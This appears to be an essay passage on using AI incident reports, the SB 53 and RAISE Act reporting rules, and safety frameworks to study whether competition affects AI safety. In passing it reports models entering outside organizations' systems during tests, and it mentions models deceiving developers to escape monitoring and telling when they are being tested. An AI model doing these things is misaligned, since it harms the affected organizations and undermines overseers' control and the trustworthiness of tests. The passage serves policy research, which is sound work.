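Because there are no catastrophes to count, researchers may study incidents instead, as they did in aviation. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had entered outside organizations' systems during tests, and OpenAI, Google and Meta acknowledged similar cases. These cases show that such failures can happen at several companies, but not which company is safest or whether competition contributed.

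The number of incidents a company reports depends on how much it tests, notices and discloses. Suppose company A runs 10,000 tests, has a serious incident in one of every 2,000, and reports them all. Company B runs 1,000 tests, has a serious incident in one of every 500, and notices and reports only half. A reports five incidents and B reports one, although A's true rate per test is a quarter of B's. Ranking the companies by reported incidents would therefore favor B, which tests less and misses half its incidents.

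Public databases have similar problems. The 2025 safety report cites the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases largely from news coverage. A company or country that gets more press attention can therefore appear to have a worse record, as may have happened with US reactors. The report defines incident reporting as documenting cases in which AI has directly or indirectly caused harm, a definition that would exclude most near-misses in aviation.

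Unlike the events recorded in older industries, such as flights through storms, tests of AI models can be repeated thousands of times under the same conditions. An independent tester can give every developer's model the same task, which would remove differences in testing effort and produce enough failures to compare models precisely. But however many times the tester runs the task on five companies' models, a study of market structure would still have only five companies to compare.

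The test results would also have to predict behavior in real use. The 2025 safety report cites an argument that tests may be unable to establish the safety of agents that make long-term plans and can tell when they are being tested. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recommends aviation's mandatory reporting and sharing of incidents as a model, but notes that there is more disagreement about how to measure AI safety than about airworthiness standards, and that rapid progress keeps changing what an audit before release must assess.

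### Reporting under California and New York law

New laws will produce more consistent records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Both laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage severe risks.

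SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

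All but the last of these categories are closer to aviation's accidents than to its incidents. A company would not have to report the theft of a model's weights under the first category if nobody was hurt, although the theft might be an important warning. Most of the 2026 cases in which models entered outside systems would probably not qualify either, because they involved no injury and, as far as the companies have disclosed, no attempt to deceive the developer. California could therefore receive almost no reports even as near-misses became more common.

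The reports will also lack a measure of exposure, such as the number of agent-hours, users or tests. California's public summaries, due annually from 2027, will combine the reports and leave out company names. Officials may be able to compare developers, but outside researchers will not be able to from the summaries.

Even with complete reporting, it would take a long time to learn how market structure affects safety. If developers reported five critical incidents a year, it would take almost 14 years to collect the 68 needed to detect a doubling of the rate in an ideal before-and-after comparison. The start of mandatory reporting will also raise the number of known incidents, even if incidents become no more frequent. Anyone who compared 2025 with 2027 could mistake this increase for an effect of new competitors or a merger.

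The published safety frameworks may be more useful for studying competition, because they concern what developers do before an accident. Researchers could compare how long each developer planned to test a model with how long it actually did, then see whether testing became shorter when a rival was about to release a new model. Kennet's study of engine overhauls similarly measured what airlines did before anything went wrong. Releases are much more common than catastrophes, so a large change in testing time might be visible within a few years. This would be direct evidence about whether competition makes developers hurry, though researchers would still need to find out how much the lost testing time affected safety.
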